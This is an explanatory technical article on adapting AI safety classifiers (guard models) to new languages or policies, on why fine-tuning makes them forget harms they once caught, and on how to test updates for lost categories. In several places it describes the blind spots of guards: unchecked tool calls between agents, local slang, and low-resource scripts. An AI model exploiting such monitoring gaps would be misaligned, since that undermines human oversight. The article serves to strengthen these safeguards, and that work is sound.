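# Adapting a safety classifier to a new language or policy without losing what it already catches

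## What a guard model covers and what localizing it changes

A guard model, or safety classifier, reads what people ask an AI system, or what the system answers, and labels the text as safe or unsafe. Many guard models are language models, usually much smaller than the chatbots they screen. Several are free to download, and an organization that needs a guard usually adapts a released one to a local language, culture or set of rules, often with a few hundred or a few thousand labeled examples. This adaptation, called localization, generally improves the guard on the local task, but it can make the guard worse at what it did well before. For example, a model that has learned to catch loan scams in a new language may let through self-harm messages that the original version stopped.

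### Where a guard sits and what it returns

A guard runs alongside the main model and can check the user's message before the main model receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project for Southeast Asian languages, defines a safeguard model by these two positions. An agent, which is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a web browser or a payment system, can be checked at more points. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes separate checks for the input, the output and each tool call.

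A guard's position in a system limits what it can catch. In a chain of several agents, OpenAI's input checks run only on the first agent, and its output checks run only on the agent that gives the final answer. Both miss a harmful tool call made in between, so catching it requires a check that the developer attaches to that tool. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs. Speed matters at this point, and AGrail, a rival agent that works through safety checklists, took about eight times as long per check as ToolSafe's guard.

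The simplest output is a binary label. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. It also yields a score, which comes from the probability of the first word of its answer (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The operator picks the threshold for blocking, so a message with an unsafe score of 0.62 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Operators can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

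### Policy, taxonomy and the basic metrics

Every label depends on a policy, the written rules on which content counts as unsafe. A policy divides unsafe content into harm categories, such as self-harm or fraud, and the full list of categories is the taxonomy. Inan and colleagues separate the taxonomy from the guidelines, which specify what is unsafe within each category. Two guards with different guidelines can both have a category for drugs and still disagree about a question on home brewing.

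A small example illustrates the usual performance measures. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, and 100 of them are unsafe under the policy. The guard flags 120 messages, of which 80 are unsafe and 40 are harmless.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe: 80/120, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags: 80/100, or 0.80.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that the guard flags: 40/900, or 0.044.
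- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.

The operator then raises the threshold, and the guard flags only 70 messages, 63 of them unsafe. Precision rises to 0.90 and recall drops to 0.63. F1 rises slightly to 0.74, even though the guard misses 17 more unsafe messages than before. A single F1 score is therefore weak evidence that an update has kept what the old version caught. Many papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes performance over all thresholds. AUPRC is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how many unsafe messages the guard misses at the threshold in use.

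All of these numbers also depend on whose policy supplied the correct answers. On a test set from OpenAI, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 68.8 (out of 100) in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public test set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The weights are the same in all four cases, but the guard's line between safe and unsafe matches the test's line more closely in some cases than in others.

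### Coverage as a table

A guard model's coverage is the set of combinations of harm category, language and form of text on which it performs acceptably. Suppose a guard model was trained on ten harm categories in English, and a team in another country adapts it to the national language with 500 labeled local messages. The team is most worried about loan scams, so every message is either a loan scam or ordinary talk about borrowing money. The table below shows which labels support each part of the guard's job after the update.

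| Harm category | English | New language, standard writing | New language, slang or mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Original training labels | New labels | New labels |
| Self-harm | Original training labels | None | None; local euphemisms unknown |
| Hate | Original training labels | None | None; local slurs unknown |
| Drugs | Original training labels | None; local law may differ | None; local law may differ |
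| Six other categories | Original training labels | None | None |

The table has 30 cells, and the 500 messages fall into two of them. The other 28 get no new examples, but retraining the whole model can change its answers there too, because the same weights produce the answers in all 30. The guard has existing abilities to lose in English, and it may have some in the new language too, because the underlying language model often handles more languages than the safety labels cover.

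Real tables are larger. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists 23 categories and nine languages, which makes 207 cells even without separating slang from standard writing. Published scores are usually averages over rows or columns. The model card for Meta's Llama Guard 3 (*Llama-Guard-3-8B*) gives one F1 score per language, from 0.943 in French down to 0.834 in Thai. Each score pools the harm categories in the test, so the card doesn't show how well the guard performs on, for example, self-harm in Thai.

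Guard models can start with few training examples for some harms and languages. The data for the first Llama Guard comprised 13,997 prompt-response pairs, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. A batch of 500 local messages would outnumber those self-harm prompts. A long list of supported languages can also include many with little training data. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages account for about 94% of its training data.

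### Three kinds of localization

A team may want the same policy in a new language. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) at Poland's NASK research institute did this by keeping Llama Guard's categories and training several classifiers on 6,487 hand-checked Polish texts. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 this way raised its macro F1 (here the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts) from 0.840 to 0.889 on their Polish test. Machine-translating English data takes less work, but the translated data contain only the harms that English speakers thought of. *SEA-Guard* lists food, traditions and history among the sensitive topics that go missing.

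Even a guard that reads a language can misunderstand local meanings. Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, give an example from Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, where "ceca" looks like the name of a trade agreement with India but serves as a slur against Indian nationals. Their classifier, trained on Singaporean forum posts, reached an AUPRC of 0.819 on Singlish, against 0.459 for Llama Guard and 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 81% of the unsafe texts, against 56% for OpenAI's service, but with lower precision (0.63 against 0.74).

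Script matters as well. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points to a gap in multilingual guards for Banglish and for text that mixes Bangla with English. Taboos differ too. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asia, includes 1,338 cultural topics that native speakers approved. Local meaning can also make an alarming word harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an earlier test of four classifiers on slurs that members of the targeted group used in solidarity. The classifiers got only about 18% to 40% of these harmless cases right.

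Finally, the policy may change while the language stays the same. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. A language model extracted the rules from each article in the original language and grouped them into local risk categories. For each rule, the researchers then generated a request that breaks it and a close variant that respects it. A guard that has learned a general notion of harm, but not the local rule, has little basis for distinguishing the two.

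In practice, these kinds of localization overlap. Foo and Khoo changed the taxonomy to fit Singapore's codes of practice while training their classifier on the local slang. Distinguishing them is still useful because a new language or slang term leaves the existing English answers correct, while a new policy can make some of them wrong.

Teams have five main routes:

- Full fine-tuning continues training on the new labels and may change every weight in the model, which makes it usable for a new language, new meanings or a new policy.
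- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, serves the same purposes but freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, list two multilingual guards built this way, CultureGuard and SEALGuard.
- A new classifier head on frozen embeddings uses a fixed model to turn each text into a list of numbers and trains only a small classifier on those numbers, as Foo and Khoo did for local meanings and a local taxonomy.
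- Merging weights combines models after training, for instance by adding to a guard the weight changes that another model underwent while learning the new language or task.
- Rewriting the policy text suits a new policy best and needs no training, provided the guard reads its rules as part of the input (a policy-conditioned guard).

Meta supports the last route for Llama Guard 4. In its guide, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it invites developers to edit the category descriptions in the prompt. But new rules are of limited use if the model can't process the language of the messages.

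### Regressions and intended changes

A guard model has regressed if an update makes it worse at something the earlier version handled. The cause may be catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the network had learned, or simply a higher threshold for flagging. But a guard that stops flagging a message has not necessarily regressed.

Suppose the country in the running example legalizes cannabis for adults. The old guard model flagged questions about growing cannabis at home, and the new one lets them through, as the team wanted. If the new model also lets through instructions for making methamphetamine, that is a regression. Both changes appear in the logs as fewer flags in the drugs category, so the team cannot tell them apart by counting lost flags.

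The written rule may stay the same when the law changes. Llama Guard's drug category covers help with *illegally* producing, transferring or consuming controlled substances, and lists cannabis as an example. Legalizing cannabis changes which messages this rule covers but leaves most of its wording intact. The guard's weights, however, still reflect labels from before the law changed.

Teams therefore need to settle the correct answer under the current policy before they count errors or negative flips, which are test items that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A sensible order is to list the old answers that the new policy reverses, correct them in the test set, and require the updated guard to still get the rest right. If a single guard serves two countries with different policies, the question about growing cannabis has two correct answers, so the operator has to specify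 which policy applies or run a separate version for each country.

### From Llama Guard to the multilingual guards

Before Llama Guard, developers could screen a chatbot with tools made for online comments, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues objected that these tools enforced fixed policies, that outsiders could not fine-tune them, and that none distinguished a user's request from an AI's answer. Their guard was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with six harm categories, and they presented it as adaptable to other taxonomies.

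They built part of that adaptability into the training by including the policy in the input and varying it from example to example. In some examples, they deleted categories that the message did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. They wanted the model to judge each message by the list in its input instead of memorizing one list.

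The Llama Guard paper tests adaptation by changing the prompt and by fine-tuning. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.837 with its own policy in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. The fine-tuning test used ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots with its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard trained on 20% of the ToxicChat training data did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

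The ToxicChat experiment is good evidence that a guard can learn a new policy with little extra training. But it measured performance only on ToxicChat, so it does not show whether the tuned guard still caught requests about weapons or self-harm under its original policy. Inan and colleagues invited others to study such trade-offs. They also did not guarantee the guard's performance in languages other than English.

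Later guards added languages quickly. Llama Guard 3 covered eight. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced 1.91 million training samples in 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard followed in October 2025. Regional projects came next, including *SEA-Guard*, covering eight languages, and *IndicGuard* (2026), covering ten South Asian languages and English. Data needs vary widely. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ConsistentGuard, a multilingual guard trained on only 1,000 samples. Other projects focused on flexibility. *SingGuard* (2026) adapts to different policies, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) handles images and several languages.

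A newer version does not always cover more. Meta offers Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, as a drop-in replacement for Llama Guard 3. But in its notes on images, Meta advises developers to keep the text in English and leaves testing in other languages to them.

Longer lists of supported languages have not made localization unnecessary. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, two of them current multilingual guards, on pairs of harmful and harmless messages in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system distinguished harmful from harmless messages less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but performance on Arabic and Hindi in Latin script stayed near chance.

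## Why learning new cases can erase old ones

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. It is still the main difficulty in continual learning, the study of models that learn from a sequence of data sets. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, trace it to a conflict between plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge, and stability, the ability to keep old knowledge.

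At least four mechanisms can make a localized guard model miss a harm it used to catch: conflicting gradients, missing labels, changed base rates and damage to features that several languages share. They can occur together, but they need different repairs, and each implies a prediction a team can check. This section uses the loan-scam update as its example. Suppose that 50 of the team's 500 messages are scams and the other 450 are ordinary talk about borrowing money.

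### Gradient interference

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient of the new examples. For a small step, the effect on the loss of an old example is approximately

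ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Take a model with only two weights, an old gradient of (2, −1), a new gradient of (−1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. The dot product is −3, so the step raises the old loss by 0.03 while it lowers the new loss by 0.02.

In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call a negative dot product between two examples' gradients interference and a positive one transfer. Both occur only when the examples depend on some of the same weights. In the loan data, many harmless messages may come from people who sound desperate for money. Teaching the guard that these messages are safe could weaken its response to desperation in general, and it also needs that response to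 recognize self-harm.

If interference causes the losses, they should be concentrated among the old examples whose gradients most oppose the new ones. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, then retested it on questions it had answered correctly. Among the old questions whose gradients had a negative dot product with the new ones, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On a general-knowledge test, the smallest Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the strongly opposed questions and 1.4% of the weakly opposed ones. Most other comparisons also showed a large gap, though one Llama model forgot medical questions at nearly the same rate in both groups (12.6% and 11.1%). The experiment used question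 answering, but a team could run the same test on a guard by computing the dot products for old test messages before the update and comparing them with the negative flips afterwards.

The formula has an important gap. If the original training reached a minimum of the old loss, the old gradient is zero there and the formula predicts no change at all. Forgetting then depends on curvature, that is, on how sharply the old loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum:

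ΔL_old ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here Δθ is the total change in the weights, and the matrix H describes the curvature in every direction. In a large network only a few directions are steep, so a random change would mostly miss them. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that nearly 10% of the real update fell on the steepest 0.06% of directions, which caused about a thousand times more forgetting than a random change of the same size would have. This alignment appeared even when the old task was recognizing images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. They attribute it to the weights left by the old task, which confine both the steep directions and the new updates to the same small subspace. Their proof covers only deep linear networks, which are simplified models, but the experiments give a reason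 not to assume that training on loan messages won't harm self-harm detection just because the topics differ.

Forgetting depends on the size of the new gradient as well as its direction. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied "confident conflicts", training tokens where the model gives one answer a high probability but the label is a different answer. When they left the most extreme of these out of the loss, forgetting nearly disappeared. They then built a version that reduces the weight of such tokens instead of removing them. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on three general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. The reduced-weight version lowered it only to 80.1, with almost the same gain in mathematics. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise attributes both forgetting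 and the loss of safety training to examples with very large gradients.

For a guard model, a confident conflict is a text that the old version flags with a high score and that is labeled safe in the new data. Sometimes the new label is right because the policy has changed, but it can also be an artifact of how the team collected its labels.

### Missing labels

Suppose the annotators of the 500 messages decided only whether each one was a loan scam. In ten of the 450 ordinary messages, debtors write that they want to die. The annotators correctly answer "no" for these, and every "no" becomes "safe" in the training file. The team has therefore added ten self-harm examples in the new language with the wrong label, while believing it added none.

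Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives such errors a lot of influence. A guard computes a number called a logit, z, and converts it into the probability that the text is unsafe, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). With y = 1 for unsafe and y = 0 for safe, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], and its gradient with respect to the logit is p − y.

If the old guard gives one of the ten messages a score of 0.95, the correct label produces a gradient of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which pushes the score up slightly, while the label "safe" produces a gradient of 0.95, which pushes it down 19 times as hard. At that score, offsetting all ten wrong labels would take 190 correctly labeled self-harm messages, more than twice the 89 in the first Llama Guard's training data.

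The 19-to-1 ratio holds only at the start, because as the score falls, the wrong labels pull on it less and the correct ones pull on it more. If a guard could not distinguish 89 correctly labeled messages from ten mislabeled ones, the score would settle at the share labeled unsafe, 89/99, or about 0.90, and the guard would still flag them all. But the loan-scam team trains only on its own 500 messages, which contain no correct self-harm labels to stop the score from falling toward zero. This is one argument for replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data.

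Image-recognition researchers have studied the same problem for years. *Knowledge Restore and Transfer for Multi-label Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) explains that when annotators label only the new classes in a picture, any objects from old classes become negative examples, which worsens the forgetting. In *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer (2022) isolated the effect of the wrong labels. They trained a network to outline 15 kinds of object and then five more. In one version of the second stage, the old objects still appeared in the pictures but were labeled "background", while in another they did not appear at all. The table gives the scores on the old classes. For comparison, a network trained on everything at once scored 55.7 on those classes.

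| Training method in the second stage | Old objects labeled "background" | Old objects absent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Replay of 20 stored samples per class | 42.2 | 48.2 |

The wrong labels lowered scores by six or seven points wherever the method had retained some of the old classes. Plain fine-tuning erased the old classes whether or not the labels were correct, so clean labels alone would not have prevented the forgetting. The network was small and had no pretraining, which makes forgetting worse, so a guard built on a large language model may forget less.

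Missing labels also harm text classifiers. In *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, Li, Liu and Shi (2020) randomly deleted labels from data sets in which annotators had marked names, such as those of people and places. Treating the unmarked names as ordinary words did more damage than having fewer labels. With 60% of the labels deleted, a standard model's F1 on one data set was 64, while a model that used only a small random sample of the unmarked text as negatives reached 88. These results show the harm of wrong negatives rather than forgetting, because the researchers did not update an existing model.

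If missing labels cause a guard's regression, the guard should mainly start missing harms that appear unlabeled in the new data, and correcting or removing those examples should prevent this. The old guard can help find them, because they are among the texts that it flags but that are labeled safe in the new data. *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar signal during training. It reduces the influence of negatives with very high scores, because annotators may have missed a label. This is risky for a guard, because some high-scoring texts labeled safe are false alarms that the team wants to correct.

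### Changed base rates

A guard can also miss old harms without having forgotten anything. Its score reflects both how much a text resembles harmful examples and how common harmful examples were in training. For an ideal classifier, the two parts add up in the logit:

logit = log [P(text | unsafe) / P(text | safe)] + log [share unsafe / share safe]

Suppose half of the original training examples were unsafe, so the second term was log(0.5/0.5), or zero. In the loan data only 10% are unsafe, so the term becomes log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. A guard that fully adapts to the new share lowers every logit by 2.20. A message that scored 0.80 had a logit of 1.39, which drops to −0.81, a score of 0.31. At a threshold of 0.5 the guard now misses it, although the message resembles harmful text as much as before.

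Recalibration restores the old decisions. The team can add 2.20 to every logit or, equivalently, lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) gives the general rule, which is to subtract the logarithm of a class's old share from its logit and add the logarithm of its new share. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that with two classes this amounts to moving the threshold. If harmful messages make up 10% of real traffic, 0.31 may be the more accurate probability, and the team's mistake is keeping a threshold it chose for a different scale.

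This explanation is easy to check on a fixed set of old cases. If only the base rate has shifted, the order of the scores is unchanged, so AUPRC stays the same while recall at the old threshold falls. Adding one constant to every score then restores the recall. If old harms now score below harmless messages, no threshold can catch them without also flagging those messages.

In practice the shift will rarely be this simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) strictly defines prior shift as a change in the shares of the classes while the examples within each class keep the same distribution. A set of loan messages in a new language breaks that condition. *Prior2Posterior* adds that the class shares in the training data can differ from the base rate a network has learned. A short fine-tuning run may also move the scores by less than the predicted amount, or move them for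 loan talk but not for English. The 2.20 is therefore a first guess, and a team would do better to fit the correction on labeled messages held out of training.

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting as the loss of information that a learner held before an update, whether or not any test score changes. They also prove that exact Bayesian updating adapts to new data without forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't update this way, but the proof implies that learning something new need not erase earlier information.

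### Shared features across languages

A multilingual guard does not need a separate self-harm detector for each language. If the underlying model represents a wish to die in much the same way in English and Thai, English labels also help it flag Thai messages. But training on loan messages in one new language might degrade features the guard also uses for several other languages, including some the team never thought to test.

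This is a hypothesis for guard models, and research on forgetting in other networks supports it only indirectly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) points out that existing theories predict which combinations of tasks cause forgetting but do not explain what happens to a network's internal representations.

A competing explanation is that the features survive and only the last layers stop using them correctly. Kalb and Beyerer tested this by feeding the internal signals of the updated network into the remaining layers of the original one. The early layers had barely changed. When the signals came from the deeper layers of the encoder, which extracts the features, the combined network kept about 90% of the original score on the old classes if the update had penalized changes to important weights, but only about 30% after plain fine-tuning. Much of the apparent forgetting under the penalties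 was therefore a bias in the final classification layers.

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar gap between accuracy and retained knowledge. They trained a network to recognize five classes of images, then trained it on a series of unrelated tasks, and its accuracy on the five classes collapsed. But when they retrained it on those classes for one pass through the data, the accuracy it regained declined only slowly as the number of intervening tasks grew. A safety classifier that had forgotten in this way would still let harmful messages through, but repairing it might take few examples.

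If shared features have degraded, recall for self-harm should drop in several languages, including ones absent from the new data. A new classifier trained on the updated guard's frozen internal features should also do worse than one trained on the original guard's features. If the two classifiers do equally well, the features still contain the information and the problem is in the final layers.

### Which localization creates which problem

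Continual-learning research sorts updates by what changes between the old data and the new. Its categories correspond roughly to the kinds of localization.

| Localization | Continual-learning setting | Correct answers for old texts |
|---|---|---|
| New language or slang, same policy | New domain | Unchanged |
| New harm category | New class | Mostly unchanged, but some "safe" texts become unsafe |
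| Revised rules for an existing category | Changed labels, or concept shift | Some reversed |

In the new-domain setting, the inputs change but the set of labels stays the same. A single guard can therefore label both languages correctly, so any regression is a failure of the training method.

New classes are harder, because the model has to distinguish all the classes it has ever learned. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, explain that plain fine-tuning fails here because its loss doesn't account for the earlier classes. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) adds that a model has trouble separating classes it never sees together. After Kalb and Beyerer's network learned trains and sheep, it mistook buses for trains and cows for sheep. A guard that learns loan scams separately might similarly label messages from an older fraud category as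 loan scams. It would still block those messages, but with the wrong category code, which is less serious than confusing a new category with "safe".

No training method can reconcile changed labels with the old ones if the guard's input does not include the policy. A guard that serves two countries, only one of which has legalized cannabis, gives a question about home growing the same score in both, so any threshold is wrong in one of them. If the training data contain equal numbers of both labels for that question, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.5, which satisfies neither policy. A larger model would not help, and replaying the old labels would add more conflicting examples.

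Once the policy is part of the input, the two cases are no longer identical, and one set of weights can in principle classify both correctly. This resembles what De Lange and colleagues call task-incremental learning, where the system is always given the task an example belongs to. Whether a guard actually follows the policy in its input has to be tested.

If the old policy no longer applies anywhere, the contradiction disappears, because the team wants the reversed answers. The classifier may still forget neighboring cases, such as questions about making methamphetamine. In *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, Hiratani (2024) analyzed a simple linear model and found that forgetting is catastrophic when the new task has similar inputs but requires different outputs, and relatively benign when the inputs differ but the outputs are similar. By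 this reasoning, a small change to the drug rules could damage the rest of the drugs category more than adding a new language under the same policy would. Hiratani confirmed the pattern only on altered images of handwritten digits.

### Task similarity and positive transfer

How similar a new language or policy is to the old ones may help predict how much the classifier will forget. Several studies found that forgetting is worst when the old and new tasks are moderately similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) built a series of second tasks by blending images from the first task with dissimilar images in varying proportions, and the intermediate blends caused the most forgetting. One intuitive explanation is that very similar tasks need the same weights, and a network can represent very different tasks separately, but moderately similar tasks use the same features for conflicting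 purposes.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on the size of the model. They calculated worst-case forgetting for two linear regression tasks, where the second is a copy of the first with a fraction α of its dimensions randomly rotated. In a model with far more weights than the data require, the normalized forgetting is α²(1 − α)². It is zero for identical tasks, peaks at 0.0625 when half of the dimensions have changed, and returns to zero when all of them have. In a model with barely enough weights to fit the data, forgetting is 2α, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar.

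*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) also reports that forgetting rose steadily in its experiments with the number of classes that the later task did not share with the first, and rose further with more data. The studies measure similarity in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues object that results for single-layer models do not carry over directly to deep networks, where forgetting depends on the weights as well as the data. A team therefore cannot infer from the theory that adding Malay to an Indonesian guard is safer than adding Finnish.

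Training on new data can also improve performance on old data. In the interference formula, a positive dot product means that learning a new example lowers the loss on an old one. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) shows that an update can improve a model's performance on an old task if the gradients of the two tasks are sufficiently aligned. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025), the loss on earlier tasks kept falling during training on a later one, provided that training on the earlier tasks had stopped before the model mastered them.

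That condition suggests that a guard might gain in a category with few original labels, such as self-harm in the first Llama Guard, because it has more room to improve there than in a category it already handles well. Correctly labeled self-harm messages in a new language could then improve detection in English too. The loan data don't provide this benefit for self-harm, and their ten mislabeled messages tend to make self-harm detection worse.

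None of this theory predicts how much a real guard model will forget. The first-order formula describes one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, and the curvature formula requires measurements on the particular model and its old data. Both formulas also describe changes in the loss, which can be large without changing any decisions if the scores stay on the same side of the threshold. Results vary widely even under the same training procedure. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the science questions that each had answered wrongly, the largest Qwen model forgot 1.7% of those it had answered correctly, and the smallest Llama model forgot 48.7%. An organization can measure how much its own guard forgets only by running the old and new versions on the same old cases.

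## How to test an update for lost categories

Suppose a guard model catches 90% of the harmful messages in each of ten categories. After an update, it catches 70% of self-harm messages and 92% in each of the other nine categories. Average recall falls only from 90% to 89.8%, which looks like noise, but the share of self-harm messages that get through has tripled from 10% to 30%. If the average also includes the new local cases, it probably rises.

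To find out whether an update has lost a category, a team has to set old cases aside before training, sort them by category, and compare the old and new classifiers' results on each case.

### Building the retention set

A retention set is a fixed collection of old cases that the team runs through the classifier before and after every update. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) suggest using either the ordinary development set or a purpose-built collection of critical cases. The purpose-built collection is better for a safety classifier, because some categories, such as self-harm, can be so rare that a random sample contains too few cases.

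The team should freeze the set before training starts, so that nobody can drop awkward items after seeing the results. *Alteron* (2026), a testing tool for text classifiers, automates this by writing the accepted test cases to a fixed file with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It also stores each version's labels and scores, and can block a release when the pass rate on a subset falls too far.

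Every test item needs labels for its harm category, language and form of text. With 100 harmful items per cell, the 30-cell table of the loan-scam example would take 3,000 items, and NVIDIA's 207 combinations of category and language would take 20,700. Few teams can build test sets that large. A reasonable compromise is to fill the cells for the most severe harms first, merge some of the others, and list the empty cells as untested.

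The set also needs harmless look-alikes, such as "these loan payments are killing me" next to a real statement of suicidal intent. Without them, a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score. The test data in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) had four parts, and only one, with 600 harmless prompts, could measure false alarms. The development data contained no harmless prompts, so the researchers left every threshold at 0.5. Tuning on those data would have lowered the thresholds without revealing any increase in false alarms.

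The test set should include harms that the old version missed as well as harms it caught. If the old version caught everything in the set, the new version can only do equally well or worse, so ordinary variation between versions looks like forgetting.

Contamination can distort the comparison in either direction. If retention items, or close copies of them, are in the new training data, the new version may classify them correctly but fail on similar messages from real users. If they were in the old version's training data, the old version's score is inflated and the loss looks larger than it is. A team that replays old examples during training therefore has to keep them out of the retention set, along with their paraphrases and translations.

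### Recording intended policy changes

Before training starts, the team can record the current correct answer next to the old one so that intended changes aren't counted as regressions. For a country that has legalized cannabis for adults, part of the record might look like this:

| Request | Old label | Current label | Reason | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cannabis at home | Unsafe | Safe | New law | Has the guard learned the change? |
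| Selling cannabis to a child | Unsafe | Unsafe | The law covers only adults | Retention |
| Making methamphetamine | Unsafe | Unsafe | No change | Retention |
| Advertising a cannabis shop | Unsafe | Undecided | The policy does not cover it | None until the team decides |

The record should also name the rule that changed, the date and the person who approved the new label. The date matters because people can explain almost any lost flag afterwards as a policy change. If one guard serves several countries, each item also needs a note of which policy applies to it.

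The team then reports the first row separately from the retention items, because in a combined result, success on cannabis could offset a failure on methamphetamine. The team should also keep the old file and save the revised labels as a new version with its own hash.

Some teams get the correct answers from a language model judge, and they have to freeze the judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a case in which updating the judge moved the scores by 0.73 standard deviations. A shift that large could make an unchanged guard appear to have regressed.

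### Comparing the versions at two thresholds

The old and updated classifiers should classify the same items, with the same policy text and software settings. The team then compares them at the shipped threshold, which users will experience, and at a matched false-positive rate, where both versions flag the same share of harmless items. In the following invented example, three updates start from the same original classifier.

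| Version | Harmless items flagged at the shipped threshold | Self-harm caught at the shipped threshold | Self-harm caught when 5% of harmless items are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guard | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Update A | 1% | 70% | 89% |
| Update B | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| Update C | 12% | 90% | 75% |

Update A's scores have mostly shifted, which a changed base rate can cause, and a lower threshold would fix the problem. Updates B and C have both become worse at separating self-harm from harmless talk, but C's loss is masked because it flags more than twice as many harmless messages. Testing only at the shipped threshold would raise the same alarm for A and B and none for C.

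*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) turns the two comparisons into a rule. It studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals, after the model is updated. A category counts as lost if recall falls by at least 10 points both at the old threshold and at one reset on stored calibration data. By this rule, only update B has lost self-harm. Ten points is lenient for a severe harm, because a fall in recall from 90% to 81% nearly doubles the number of missed messages but would not count as a loss.

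The matched comparison needs a score for every item. *TWGuard* (2026), a localized guard, computes this score from the probability of the first word of its answer, as Llama Guard does. The paper also reports the false-positive rate, because false alarms in the developers' deployments annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

The comparison also needs many harmless items. If the old guard flags 10 of 200, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%, so the match is rough. The team should choose the matching threshold on separate data and count the flagged items directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found that the public code for one set of guardrails estimated the rates by interpolation. For one classifier, the code reported a false-positive rate of 50%, but a direct count gave 1.5% (23 of 1,500).

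The report on an update should list recall before and after the update for every cell, with the number of items, and name the worst cell. The worst cell always looks bad partly by chance. If a guard catches exactly 90% of harms in all 30 cells and each cell has 50 items, the lowest measured recall will typically be around 80%. Retesting the worst cell on a fresh batch of items is an easy way to check whether the loss is real.

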